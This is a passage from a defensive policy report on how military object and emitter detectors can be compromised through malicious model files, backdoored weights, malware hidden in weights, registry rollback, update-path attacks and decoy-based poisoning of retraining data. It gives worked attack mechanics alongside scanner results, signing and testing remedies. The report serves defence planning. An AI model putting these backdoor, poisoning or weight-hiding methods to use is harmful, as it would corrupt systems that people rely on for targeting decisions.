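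Another flaw arose because Keras silently ignored its "safe mode" setting when loading an older type of file that can contain code. Google's security team at first declined to fix this, saying it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary." The Keras developers later fixed it.

Safetensors avoids this problem by leaving out the description of how the model works. That description has to come from somewhere else, usually as Python code. If an engineer downloads the code from the same untrusted page as the weights, the attacker can put the malicious command in the code.

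### Unsafe files on public hubs

Military engineers who start from a public model will often find it on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Qin and colleagues studied 10,023 popular repositories created there between July 2025 and June 2026. They found that 929 of the repositories (9.3 percent) contained pickle-based files, 9,544 in total. Publishers of these files included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

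Most pickle files are harmless. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 5,840 of the 9,544 files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and had no valid result for the other 685. An engineer would therefore get no clear answer for about 39 percent of the files. The "unsafe" label was not much help either, because the researchers classed all 21 as benign.

Estimates of the number of malicious files vary because people count different things. Digregorio and colleagues cite figures showing that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That count includes files that merely could do something dangerous. They also cite research that monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models, which shows that real attacks happen but are rare, though the researchers would have missed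 any that their tools couldn't recognise.

### How well do scanners work?

Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested three free scanners on artificial pickle and PyTorch files. They grouped near-identical files together, which left 70 malicious and 65 harmless groups:

| Scanner | Groups with a verdict | Malicious groups detected | Harmless groups flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 135 of 135 | 70 | 60 |
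| Fickling | 110 of 135 | 60 | 50 |
| ModelScan | 67 of 135 | 22 | 0 |

Every verdict ModelScan returned was correct, but it returned none for 48 of the 70 malicious groups. A programme that accepts any file the scanner doesn't flag would have accepted all 48. The other two scanners flagged those 48, but they also flagged nearly every harmless group they judged. The harmless files may have been unusually hard to classify, since many rebuilt custom objects in ways that a cautious scanner would reasonably treat as suspicious.

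Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern in tests on real files. Fickling flagged almost every harmless file, while ModelScan flagged only about 4 percent but couldn't analyse roughly 30 percent of the files. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. At that rate, a programme that downloaded 1,000 harmless models would have about 250 false alarms to investigate, and its staff might soon start to dismiss alarms without checking them.

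Scanners also miss files because machine-learning libraries load pickles in many ways. Liu, Meng and colleagues (*The Art of Hide and Seek*, 2025) identified 22 loading paths in five widely used libraries, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely.

DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, steps through a model file's instructions without executing the dangerous ones, then classifies their purpose. It detected all 92 malicious models in its test set and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the 959 harmless ones. The same team built the scanner and the test set, so the scanner may do worse against attackers who have studied it. Converting models to safetensors on an isolated computer and rejecting any file that fails to convert would depend less on recognising new attack techniques.

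### Altered weights, graphs and settings

None of these scanners would flag a detector that loads normally but fails to detect marked trucks. The simplified detector from the section on poisoning scored an object as *s* = *u*·*x* + *v*·*t*, where *t* is 1 if the mark is visible. An attacker who can edit the stored file can set *v* to a large negative number directly, without the many altered frames a data poisoner needs to push it below zero.

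Real networks have no single weight for the mark, so an attacker would more likely copy the detector and train the copy privately on poisoned images. The attacker could retry until the backdoor worked and accuracy on ordinary footage looked normal, then put the copy in the registry. This removes many of the difficulties that poisoners faced in the laboratory studies. Dunnett and colleagues, for example, fooled Faster R-CNN far more often when they controlled the training software than when they only altered the data, and an attacker who can replace the finished file controls the training software too.

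The attacker could also add a backdoor by changing the computation graph, inserting a few operations that detect the mark and lower the vehicle's score. ONNX, a common format for moving models between programs, allows only a limited set of operations, which makes it hard to run arbitrary code. But the backdoor would only need to compare and multiply numbers. Retraining would change the weights but could leave the added operations in place. However, engineers can spot extra operations by comparing the graph with the approved design, while they can't find a backdoor in the weights this way.

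Some graph formats are more dangerous. According to Digregorio and colleagues, TensorFlow's SavedModel format can run arbitrary code by design. They also cite research showing that a model's operations can access files and the network while it runs. Such a model could load normally and attack the computer later.

The configuration file may be the easiest target. A detector usually outputs a number for each vehicle type, and the configuration file translates that number into a name. Swapping two lines could make every missile launcher appear on the operator's screen as a civilian truck. An attacker could also raise the confidence needed to report a vehicle from 50 to 99 percent, which would hide many vehicles without changing the model's weights.

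Weights can also carry hidden data. A standard 32-bit weight uses 23 bits for the fine detail of its value. Overwriting the last 8 of them changes the weight by less than about 0.003 percent, which would rarely affect what the detector reports. With one byte hidden in each weight, a model with 10 million weights could carry 10 megabytes. In *EvilModel* (2021), Wang, Liu and Cui hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in a 178-megabyte image classifier and reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

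The hidden data does nothing until another program extracts it. An attacker could hide a malicious program in a model to get it into a classified network, or hide stolen documents in one to get them out. Converting the weights to 16-bit numbers would destroy anything in those last 8 bits, but an attacker who expected the conversion could use bits that survive it.

### Approving the wrong version

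An attacker may only need to change a registry's aliases or tags, without altering any model. Suppose version 9 of the drone's detector missed a new type of launcher and version 12 fixed the problem. Someone who moved the "champion" alias back to version 9 would bring the fault back to the fleet at the next update. The files would still be genuine, with the right hashes and valid signatures. Changing the tag on a rejected version to "approved" could also release a model that had failed its tests.

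Kliukovkin calls the first of these a rollback attack and notes that an attacker could also substitute a different model signed by the same team. The drone might then receive a detector for ships. To prevent these attacks, the update system needs to get the expected file's exact hash, or at least the model's name and version, from a source that the registry's users can't change. For example, an official could sign a release order containing the hash of version 12, and the update system would reject any file with a different hash.

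### Flaws in registry software

A registry is also an ordinary server, with accounts, passwords and bugs. MLflow had several serious flaws in 2026. In February, *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described a built-in default password that let remote attackers act as the administrator, and rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026) described another flaw that let anyone who could reach the server read its files without logging in.

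The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, lists flaws in MLflow that let users tamper with models. According to *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* (2026), in some configurations MLflow failed to check permissions on certain uploads, so users could overwrite models that belonged to others. The flaw in *CVE-2026-4137* affected models after they left the registry. MLflow put downloaded files in temporary folders that other users of the same computer could write to, so an attacker could change a model just before it loaded, and checking its hash at download would not have caught the change.

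*MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported in August that hackers were exploiting another MLflow flaw to steal passwords and other secrets. Stolen cloud credentials could give an attacker access to the storage that holds the registry's model files. The attacker could then replace a file without using the registry.

### What model signing proves

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published version 1.0 of its model signing specification in April 2025. The model's publisher hashes each file in the model's folder, lists the file names and hashes, and signs the list. Before loading the model, the user checks the signature and recomputes every hash. If one weight or one line of the configuration has changed, a hash will not match.

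Publishers can sign model files with their own keys or certificates, or with a short-lived certificate that is tied to a login and recorded in a public log. Checking signatures made with these short-lived certificates requires a connection to public services, so classified networks would need keys or certificates that the department manages itself.

A model's signature, like a dataset's, detects only changes made after signing, so it doesn't reveal a backdoor that was already there. It also doesn't show how the files arrived. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a model uploaded to two registries can carry the same signature in both.

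A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that signing just the weights still let an attacker alter templates and other supporting files. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs would have prevented the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

Signatures also stop matching when engineers convert a model. For example, they may quantize a detector by rounding its weights so that it fits on a drone's small computer. If the rounding step is 0.01, a weight of 0.7314 becomes 0.73. The new file has a different hash, so the original signature no longer covers it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes this gap for language models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every such change requires new hashes and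 a new signature. The drone programme would need to test and sign the rounded version, and record which original it came from.

So far, signing models is more common than checking the signatures. NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue, but Kliukovkin found that users still have to set up their own checks for when their systems download a model. He has proposed building the checks into KServe so that a model won't start if its signature is missing. A warning alone would not be enough, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature and the system would still run the model.

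Hashing a model file during the download adds too little time to justify skipping the check. In Kliukovkin's tests, hashing a 140-gigabyte model while it downloaded added less than 0.1 percent to the time, compared with 53 percent for hashing it afterwards.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its starting model, datasets and software libraries. CycloneDX, a common standard for listing software parts, has a version for machine learning. If investigators found that a public dataset had been poisoned, they could search these lists for every model trained on it.

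The list is only the supplier's statement about the model, and signing it would not make it true or complete. A supplier could deliberately leave out a dataset, or might not know what went into the public model it started from. Testers can check some entries, for instance by comparing a listed library's hash with that of the installed copy, but they usually can't tell from the weights which images a detector learned from.

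The Department of War has cyber working groups review bills of materials throughout a system's life and use them in risk assessments. But Manual 5000.103 does not specifically require a list of datasets or starting models, so a programme could deliver a complete list of its software without listing the data and starting model that shaped the detector's weights.

### Military software factories

A software factory can block many of these attacks if it handles model files as strictly as other software. The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) covers automated security tests, checks of outside software components and monitoring of bills of materials, but only about one of its more than 160 pages is on AI and machine learning. The Department of War's manual adds penetration testing of a factory's people, processes and tools.

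The department also has stores of hardened container images. The best known is Iron Bank, run by the Air Force's Platform One, whose images are stripped down and scanned for known flaws. This helps protect the software that loads a detector. But if the detector's weights arrive separately, as they usually do in KServe, they bypass the checks on the container. Packing them into the container would give them a fixed hash and a signature, but a scan for known software flaws would still not detect a backdoor in the weights.

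A factory that uses an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, must also decide whether to trust the model's source. The factory can convert the files to a safer format, record their hashes and keep an internal copy so that later changes on the public site have no effect, but it can't undo anything the developer or an earlier attacker put in the weights. None of the test types in Manual 5000.103 is specifically for imported models, so a working group would have to combine several types, such as supply chain testing and threat hunting.

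### What would an ordinary cyber test find?

Testers who attack a registry as they would any other server should find many of its weaknesses, if the registry is within the test boundary. Manual 5000.103 already requires them to check for flaws listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which would include the ones in MLflow.

| Weakness | Would an ordinary test find it? |
|---|---|
| Default password, missing permission check or unpatched server | Yes, with scans and penetration testing |
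| Software that loads any pickle file | Probably, if testers treat model files as programs |
| One person can move the alias without a second approval | Only if testers know what the alias controls |
| Altered configuration or graph | Only if someone compares it with the approved design |
| Backdoor in an approved model's weights | Probably not, because the server is working correctly |
| Data hidden in the weights | Probably not |

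Penetration testers often stop once they have administrator access, because that already counts as a serious finding. When testing a registry, they could go further and replace the detector with a harmless test version that labels every vehicle "TEST". They could then see whether the update system accepts it, whether anyone notices and how long the programme takes to restore the right version. If the test version reached a drone in the laboratory, a backdoored one could too.

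## What do retraining and over-the-air updates expose?

An enemy can influence retraining by choosing what a drone's camera sees, whereas tampering with a model registry requires an account or a software flaw. Over-the-air updates reach a drone by radio or satellite instead of through a maintainer's laptop, which leaves less time for anyone to notice a problem.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the drones run version 12 of the vehicle detector and engineers are preparing version 13:

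| Step | What happens | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Field data | Drones record video over enemy territory | Stage scenes for the camera |
| Selection | A program picks the frames worth labelling | Design scenes that the program will pick, or change its settings |
| Labelling | Version 12 draws provisional boxes and people correct them | Enter false labels, or exploit version 12's mistakes |
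| Retraining | Servers continue training from version 12's weights | Alter the training code, or swap the dataset just before the run |
| Acceptance test | A program compares version 13 with version 12 | Lower the pass mark, or corrupt the test images |
| Signing | An automated account signs the new files | Steal the key, or submit a different file for signature |
| Transmission | The files travel by radio or satellite | Block the update, or replay an old one |
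| Installation | The drone checks the files and loads them | Supply files that don't belong together |
| Rollback | The drone returns to version 12 if version 13 fails | Force a return to a weaker version, or prevent a return |

If a program signs every model that passes the acceptance test, someone who can edit the pass mark can release a bad model without stealing the signing key. A badly chosen pass mark can also let a bad model through, even if no one tampers with it. In an earlier example, missile launchers made up 0.5 percent of the vehicles in the footage. If version 13 missed every launcher but did one percentage point better on all other vehicles, it would beat version 12 by about half a point overall. A separate pass mark for each vehicle type would catch this failure.

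### Poisoning through the camera

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages. The users had ordinary accounts and didn't break into anything. An enemy on the ground could try something similar against a drone that gathers its own training data, although engineers handle that data before the model trains on it.

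Suppose the drones record a million frames in a month and engineers can label only 10,000. The enemy parks canvas decoys of missile launchers at one site, and they appear in 2,000 frames. If the engineers select frames at random, the batch will contain about 20 decoy frames. But engineers often prefer frames on which the current detector is least certain, because training on those should improve it most, and the detector is likely to be uncertain about decoys. If half the decoy frames were selected this way, the batch would contain 1,000 of them.

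Labelling them is awkward. Suppose analysts recognise the decoys and have them labelled as background. If nothing in the picture distinguishes a decoy from a real launcher, the detector minimises its average loss by reporting a launcher with confidence

*p* = *R*/(*R* + *D*)

where *R* is the number of real launcher images in the training set and *D* is the number of decoy images. With 500 real launchers and 20 decoys, *p* is 96 percent. With 1,000 decoys it is 33 percent, and a detector that reports only what it is at least 50 percent sure of would stop reporting launchers. If the analysts mistake the decoys for launchers instead, the new detector gets better at finding decoys, and the enemy can draw missiles onto canvas. Labelling everything that looks like a launcher as a launcher, and leaving an analyst or another sensor to sort out the decoys, avoids the first problem at the price of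 more false alarms.

Retraining is most vulnerable to poisoning for vehicles that appear in few training images. The 1,000 decoy frames would outnumber the launcher images two to one, even though they would make up less than 1 percent of a training set of 110,000 images. That is far below the share that Liezenga and colleagues poisoned in their tests on military vehicles.

The enemy could also exploit the detector's own mistakes. Suppose camouflage netting hides trucks from version 12, and the pipeline accepts that version's confident answers as labels without human review. The netted trucks then enter the training set labelled as empty ground, and version 13 misses them more reliably. An enemy might even weaken the detector by hiding its launchers for several months. If engineers retrained only on recent footage, the detector could get worse at recognising launchers, because networks tend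 to get worse at tasks missing from their latest training data.

Poisoning a detector through its retraining data is difficult because the enemy doesn't know which flights supply the data, how engineers choose frames or when they retrain, and it can't easily check the result. A backdoor triggered by a mark on truck roofs would be especially difficult, since honest labellers would have to label the marked trucks in a way that helped the attack. Decoys need less precision, and armies already build them for other reasons, so an enemy might poison a detector unintentionally.

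Engineers can limit the damage by capping the number of frames from any one site. With a cap of 100 per month, the decoy site's 100 frames in the example would lower *p* only to 83 percent, and the enemy would need more than five such sites to push *p* below 50 percent. Engineers can also mix older images into every training run and compare versions 12 and 13 on the same footage. If that footage contained launchers, an analyst who looked at the objects on which the versions disagreed would soon notice the missing ones.

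### Project AMMO

The best public example of fast military retraining is the Navy's Project AMMO, which updates the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines and other targets. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, said these models need frequent updates because seabeds differ and adversaries change their tactics, according to Latent AI, one of the project's contractors. Five companies won agreements to build prototypes in the fall of 2022 and later moved into production, according to ExecutiveBiz.

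The Navy tried the whole loop at an exercise in the fall of 2023. It collected sensor data, trained new models and sent them back to operators, according to Domino Data Lab, another of the five. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that update time fell by 97 percent, from six months to a few days, figures that Verdict traces to DIU. Domino now claims a bigger improvement in *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, with retraining cut from 12 months to 6 days and deployment from 6 months to 6 days. The old times are uncertain, and DIU and Domino both have an interest in the project's success, but they agree that an update now takes days.

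In April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand its role. The Star's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (2026) reports that Domino's software could train underwater drones to identify new types of mines within days.

An enemy could scatter harmless objects shaped like a new mine, wait for the Navy to inspect them, label them as junk and retrain its model, and then lay real mines in the same casings. Labeling each object correctly may require a diver or a camera, and a six-day retraining cycle leaves little time for that. But the short cycle would also let the Navy replace a poisoned model within days of discovering the poisoning.

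Other Navy systems are also adopting retraining. In October 2026 Applied Intuition announced a contract, reportedly worth $25 million, to put perception software on five destroyers. Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026) reports that the software combines camera and infrared video to track nearby vessels and sends selected clips ashore for retraining. A fishing boat that sailed past repeatedly could end up in the training data. At an exercise in summer 2026, Lockheed Martin and the Navy also demonstrated a "rapidly retrainable" sonar system for hunting submarines, according to Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026).

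### What a secure update system checks

Model signing leaves gaps even when every file is honest, since an attacker can replay an old release or combine signed files from different releases. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design that grew out of research published in 2010, closes these gaps by dividing the signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
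| Root | The list of keys that the other roles may use, and how many must sign | An attacker continuing to use a stolen key after its replacement |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each approved file | Altered or substituted files |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the targets lists that belong together | Mixing files from different releases |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the newest | Hiding the existence of a newer release |

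The root and targets keys can stay offline, where an intruder on the update server can't reach them. The drone stores the highest version number it has received for each list and rejects anything lower, which prevents an attacker from rolling it back to an older version.

Mixing versions can be dangerous for a detector. If version 13 listed the vehicle types in a different order, a drone with the new weights and the old configuration would misname vehicles, as in the earlier example of swapped lines. Both files would still have valid signatures. If different teams publish weights and configurations in separate targets lists, the drone can use the snapshot to determine which versions of the lists belong together.

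Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. Its image repository holds all approved files and uses offline keys. Its director repository uses online keys and specifies which files each vehicle should install. The vehicle's main computer installs a file only if both repositories authorize it. An intruder who took over the director could not introduce a new malicious file, but could send an unsuitable combination of genuine ones. A drone with separate computers for flight, radio and vehicle detection could use the same arrangement.

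These designs don't fit weapons perfectly. The timestamp works because a device normally contacts its server often, but a drone under radio jamming may not be able to. The drone then can't distinguish an enemy withholding version 13 from a simple loss of contact. Rollback protection also makes it harder to withdraw a bad model, because engineers have to release the old model again under a higher version number or the drone will reject it.

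Suppose version 13 learned from the decoys. It passes the acceptance test, and the release officials sign its hash. Its version number is higher than the last one, the snapshot lists it with the right configuration, the timestamp is fresh, and both Uptane repositories approve it. Each check gives the correct result but, like a plain signature, doesn't test what the model learned. A secure update system would deliver the poisoned model to the whole fleet quickly and reliably, though its records would at least show which drones had installed it.

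### The CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved, and the file was genuine. The company tested new versions of its program extensively and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Content updates, which told the program what suspicious behaviour to look for, went through an automatic validator and then to every customer at once.

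CrowdStrike's analysis traced the crash to a new type of content that had 21 fields, when the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier content had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never needed the missing value. The July update was the first to require it, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed. The validator had passed the update because it assumed that the program would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed each time they started, so people had to repair them by hand.

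A model's weights resemble that content file. A programme might test the detector's software thoroughly but send out new weights as mere data, even though the weights determine what the drone reports. An acceptance test can also share its pipeline's mistakes, as CrowdStrike's validator did. If engineers draw the test and training images from the same batch, the decoys will appear in both with the same labels, and a detector that misses launchers may score well.

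CrowdStrike later began releasing content in stages, which would also be a sensible precaution for models. Staging exposes a crash on the first few computers, but a detector that ignores one kind of vehicle could run on ten drones for weeks without anyone noticing. A drone should also keep the previous model on board so that it can switch back without a working network.

### When should a new model reopen a cyber test?

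The Department of War's Manual 5000.103 lists changes that should lead testers to reassess risks, including in systems already in service. A retrained detector fits at least the entry for changed components, though the manual doesn't mention retraining. The reassessment can be a meeting and a memo rather than a new attack by testers. Government teams must separately evaluate the draft procedures for installing updates. The manual assigns penetration tests of government-owned software factories to the government and tests of contractor-owned ones to the contractor, although contracts can also provide for government-led tests at a contractor's facilities.

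Operational testers have a stricter rule. Manual 5000.96, the Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), requires test strategies to include testing in realistic mission scenarios "for each software release", covering survivability as well as performance. Software factories and their pipelines must also undergo testing against realistic threats, especially when they connect to the operational system, as an over-the-air pipeline does. Testers must confirm that rollback exists and works, and validate it in operational tests under representative conditions. Regression testing looks for new faults in parts that nobody meant to change, and the manual defines it as testing triggered by a modification. However, test organizations may decide when to repeat a readiness review, based on mission risk or significant changes to the programme.

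The newest rules, in force since September 8, are in the Department of War's Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026). The instruction requires "continuous or periodic" adversarial security testing of automated pipelines, source code repositories and running applications. Programmes must still hold periodic independent government cyber tests, which automated testing doesn't replace. For AI, programmes must set performance benchmarks, meet them before deployment and monitor them during use.

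Whether all of this applies to a new set of weights is less clear. The instruction defines software as computer programs plus the recorded information needed to produce them, such as source code, algorithms and formulas. It doesn't mention model weights or training data. A programme could reasonably count them as "related material", but a programme short of time could argue that they aren't. The instruction does require a record of models and significant datasets "used to generate or test software", but that wording fits an AI coding assistant better than a drone's vehicle detector.

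None of the three documents specifies how much a model must change before testers have to attack the system again. The Navy's operational testers can skip a new round of testing if no change has opened a new attack path. They might conclude that retraining never requires a new round, since version 13 of a model uses the same ports and files as version 12. But repeating the full test for every new version would be impractical, because retraining every six days would produce about 60 models a year.

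A workable rule would set separate tests for the model and the pipeline. Every new model would get automatic tests, including a pass mark for each vehicle type and a comparison with the previous model. Testers would attack the pipeline on a regular schedule, and again whenever the programme added a data source, changed labelling companies, adopted a new starting model, or changed how it selects frames or delivers updates. The DoD manual on AI already calls for test plans to state how often models are trained, so planners would know how many releases to expect between pipeline tests.

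Testers could include the camera in such an attack without breaking into anything. They could park decoys on a test range, film them from a drone for a few weeks, let the footage go through the normal selection and labelling, and retrain an isolated copy of the detector. They would learn how many decoy frames reached the training set, whether anyone questioned those frames, and whether the new version still found the real launchers.

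## What does electronic warfare reprogramming show about updating models in the field?

When enemies change their signals, engineers already update the mission data files that define how a military aircraft recognises and responds to emitters, such as radars and radios. This job, known as electronic warfare reprogramming, changes what the aircraft recognises without changing its flight software. On the F-35 fighter, testing these files properly has been harder than writing them. Engineers can at least read a mission data file, whereas they can't usefully read a model's weights.

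### From a recorded signal to a loaded aircraft

An F-35 on patrol picks up radar pulses and has to work out what sent them. A much simplified entry in its files might describe one type of air-defence radar like this:

| Property | Accepted range |
|---|---|
| Frequency | 9.0 to 9.2 gigahertz |
| Time between pulses | 400 to 450 microseconds |
| Pulse length | 1 to 2 microseconds |

If all three measurements fall within the ranges, the aircraft reports that type of radar. The files also control how the sensors search, according to the operational test office, DOT&E. The United States makes a complete set of files, called a mission data load, for each major region where the jet might fight, and another for testing and training.

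Each update starts with recordings from F-35s and other aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, units send the recordings to reprogramming centres in the United States after the aircraft land. Engineers there look for signals that have changed and decide whether the changes justify a new file. For the F-35, this happens at the US Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps personnel work alongside civilians and contractors. Australia and Britain have their own F-35 laboratory on the same base.

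Laboratory staff write the new load and test it by feeding simulated radar signals into F-35 equipment. Test aircraft may also fly with it. The laboratory then sends the load electronically to operational units, which install it on their jets.

### The unrecognised radar of 2022

In February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, twelve US F-35s arrived in Germany. They spent the next three months recording signals from air defences along NATO's eastern edge. Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded the wing, later said that he believed one site was an SA-20, a Russian surface-to-air missile system, based on intelligence reports and his own knowledge, but the jet didn't identify it as one. He thought the system was "operating, potentially, in a war reserve mode that we haven't seen before," according to Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023). A war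 reserve mode is a way of operating a radar that a country keeps secret until it fights.

The F-35 still flagged the signal as unidentified. Troops updated the data and reloaded it, and after that NATO aircraft could identify and locate the system. Andrle did not say where the site was, though his airmen had observed air defences in both Ukraine and the Russian province of Kaliningrad. His account confirms that the F-35 failed to identify the radar, but his explanation for the failure was tentative.

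If he was right, the simplified entry above shows how it could happen. A radar that sent pulses every 700 microseconds in its secret mode would match no entry. The enemy would not need to break into the laboratory or the jet, because peacetime recordings contain only the signals it chooses to transmit. The trick would soon stop working, however, because once the enemy uses the secret mode, the other side can record it and the laboratory can add a line to the file.

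### How long does an update take?

Colonel Larry Fenner told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2024 that warplane reprogramming used to follow an "industrial model", with new files perhaps once or twice a year. Fenner commanded the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which the Air Force created in 2021 partly to speed up reprogramming. During the F-35's development, which ended in 2018, the laboratory needed several months to create, test and verify the load for a single region.

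Reprogramming can go faster in an emergency. *US quickly updated Israeli F-35s after Hamas attack, officials say* (Losey, 2023) reported that the F-35 programme got updated files to Israel in a week to a week and a half after the October 2023 attack. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, called this a good sign but said the programme was "still not where it needs to be" on mission data. A year later, a Navy press release said that the squadron running the laboratory had halved the time it took to produce files for Marine Corps F-35s.

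Colonel Josh Koslov, the wing's previous commander, said that more than half of about 70 Air Force systems could be updated within three hours (Losey, 2024, *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*). He didn't say whether the F-35 was one of them, and Fenner later declined to give the current cycle time. The three-hour figure may not apply to the F-35, since a simple jammer may need far less testing than a jet that combines several sensors.

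Testing has been a persistent weakness. The laboratory needs many signal generator channels to simulate the radars of a modern air-defence network. In 2019 it upgraded each of its two test lines from three high-fidelity channels to eight, but a 2014 study by the F-35 programme office had recommended 16 to 20. DOT&E judged that eight could not reproduce a realistic mix of modern missile systems and their supporting radars. Some of the equipment also failed to pass signals to the sensors as they would arrive in open air.

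Flight tests could have made up for some of this, but in 2020 the programme office cut funding for flight-testing new loads, which left only laboratories that DOT&E considered inadequate. A year later, according to its *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, DOT&E was still asking the programme to finish defining what the laboratory would need for Block 4, the jet's next major upgrade. Block 4 has run late, and in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, expected it no earlier than 2031.

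Mission data usually took longer to finish than the flight software it had to work with, so engineers bundled the two after most of the software testing was over. The combination that pilots flew had therefore received little or no testing. A drone programme could repeat this mistake by testing a new detector with last month's configuration file.

### How far does the comparison go?

Mission data and learned models have a lot in common as things to attack, but they differ in how engineers can check them.

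| | Mission data | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| What an update changes | Entries and search settings | Weights |
| Flight software | Can stay the same | Can stay the same |
| What an enemy can do without a computer | Withhold signals or transmit misleading ones | Stage scenes or signals that end up in the training data |
| Where an intruder could alter it | Laboratory, transmission system, loading equipment | Training pipeline, registry, update path |
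| How engineers can check a change | Read the changed entries, then test | Test, and compare results with the old version |
| What a small change can affect | Mainly signals near the changed ranges | Potentially every input |

Suppose engineers widen the pulse interval in the simplified entry to 400–700 microseconds so that it covers the secret mode. Another engineer can compare the new line with the rest of the file. If a civilian weather radar uses the same frequency and pulse length and sends a pulse every 600 microseconds, the second engineer can see that the new entry also matches that radar, and could ask for two narrow ranges instead of one wide one.

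A learned model has no such line to read. It might give each radar type *k* a score *s*ₖ and convert the scores into confidences with

*p*ₖ = e^(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ)

where *j* runs over all the types. If a signal scores 3 for radar A and 1 for radar B, the model is 88 percent confident that it is A. Now engineers add a third type, C, and leave all the old weights alone. If the same signal happens to score 3 for C as well, confidence in A falls to 47 percent, and a system that reports only what it is at least 50 percent sure of stops reporting A. Retraining normally changes the old weights too, so the side effects can spread much further.

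Retraining a model can therefore require much more testing than changing one radar's entries. Suppose a region has 200 types of radar with five modes each, and testing one mode with a signal generator takes three minutes. After a change to one radar's entries, testers could check its five modes in 15 minutes and then sample some others. After retraining, they would want to repeat all 1,000 tests, taking 50 hours on one test line. Replaying recorded signals through the model on an ordinary computer would be much quicker and would catch many mistakes, but it would not test the antennas, receivers and other sensors that the model depends on in flight.

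Engineers can read the entries in mission data, but they still need to test changes, because reading one correct entry shows them little about how it interacts with the rest of the system. The files direct the sensors' search, so a new entry could take listening time away from other frequencies. DOT&E also found that some software changes on the F-35 damaged functions that had worked before, because the jet's avionics, weapons and mission data are so closely integrated.

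Misleading signals are a similar problem for mission data and learned models. An enemy could make an air-defence radar imitate a civilian one. Engineers can list both possibilities in the mission data and show the pilot that the signal is ambiguous. A learned model's confidence would depend on the mix of signals in its training data, as with the decoys in the retraining example, so the enemy could shift it by transmitting more often.

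### What happens when the identification is learned?

Learned systems are starting to work alongside these files. Lockheed Martin (2026), which builds the F-35, announced in February that it had flown a jet with a machine-learned model that identifies emitters. In the test, called Project Overwatch, the model resolved cases where an emitter's identity was ambiguous. Engineers on the ground then used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model "within minutes" and reloaded it for the next flight. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the model was small enough to run on the jet's own computers and that Lockheed Martin had paid for the work itself.

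Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, points out that the total time for the update is unknown, since engineers also had to get the flight data before retraining and return the new model for loading afterward. The announcement didn't include accuracy figures or describe any tests between retraining and reloading. The update was a demonstration, and Lockheed Martin described putting the model into service only as a possibility.

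During the test flight, the pilot saw identifications from both the existing system and the model. Showing both is a useful safeguard. If a poisoned model labeled a known missile radar harmless, the older system's identification would probably differ, and engineers could examine every such mismatch after the flight. The safeguard is weakest for new signals because the older system has no entry for them, and identifying new signals quickly is one of the main reasons for using a model.

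Automatic labelling also removes the check that engineers ordinarily provide by studying a new signal before deciding what to put in the file. If a tool labels signals and the model learns them within minutes, one wrong label could reach the next flight. An enemy could try to cause such errors by sending odd signals one day and watching how the jets behave the next. If the jets began to avoid an empty field, that would suggest the trick had worked, although pilots change their routes for many other reasons. An enemy would usually get less feedback from decoys parked in front of a drone's camera.

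Fenner wanted to automate the search for unusual signals, first in the reprogramming centres and later on aircraft in flight, but in 2024 he had not yet found convincing tools. Trevithick describes a further goal, called cognitive electronic warfare, in which an aircraft would analyse an unknown signal, choose a response and update itself during the mission, then pass what it had learned to other aircraft. An enemy's transmission could then change an aircraft's behaviour without any laboratory reviewing the update, and the effects of a misleading signal could spread through a formation before any aircraft landed.

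### How did testers treat the laboratory?

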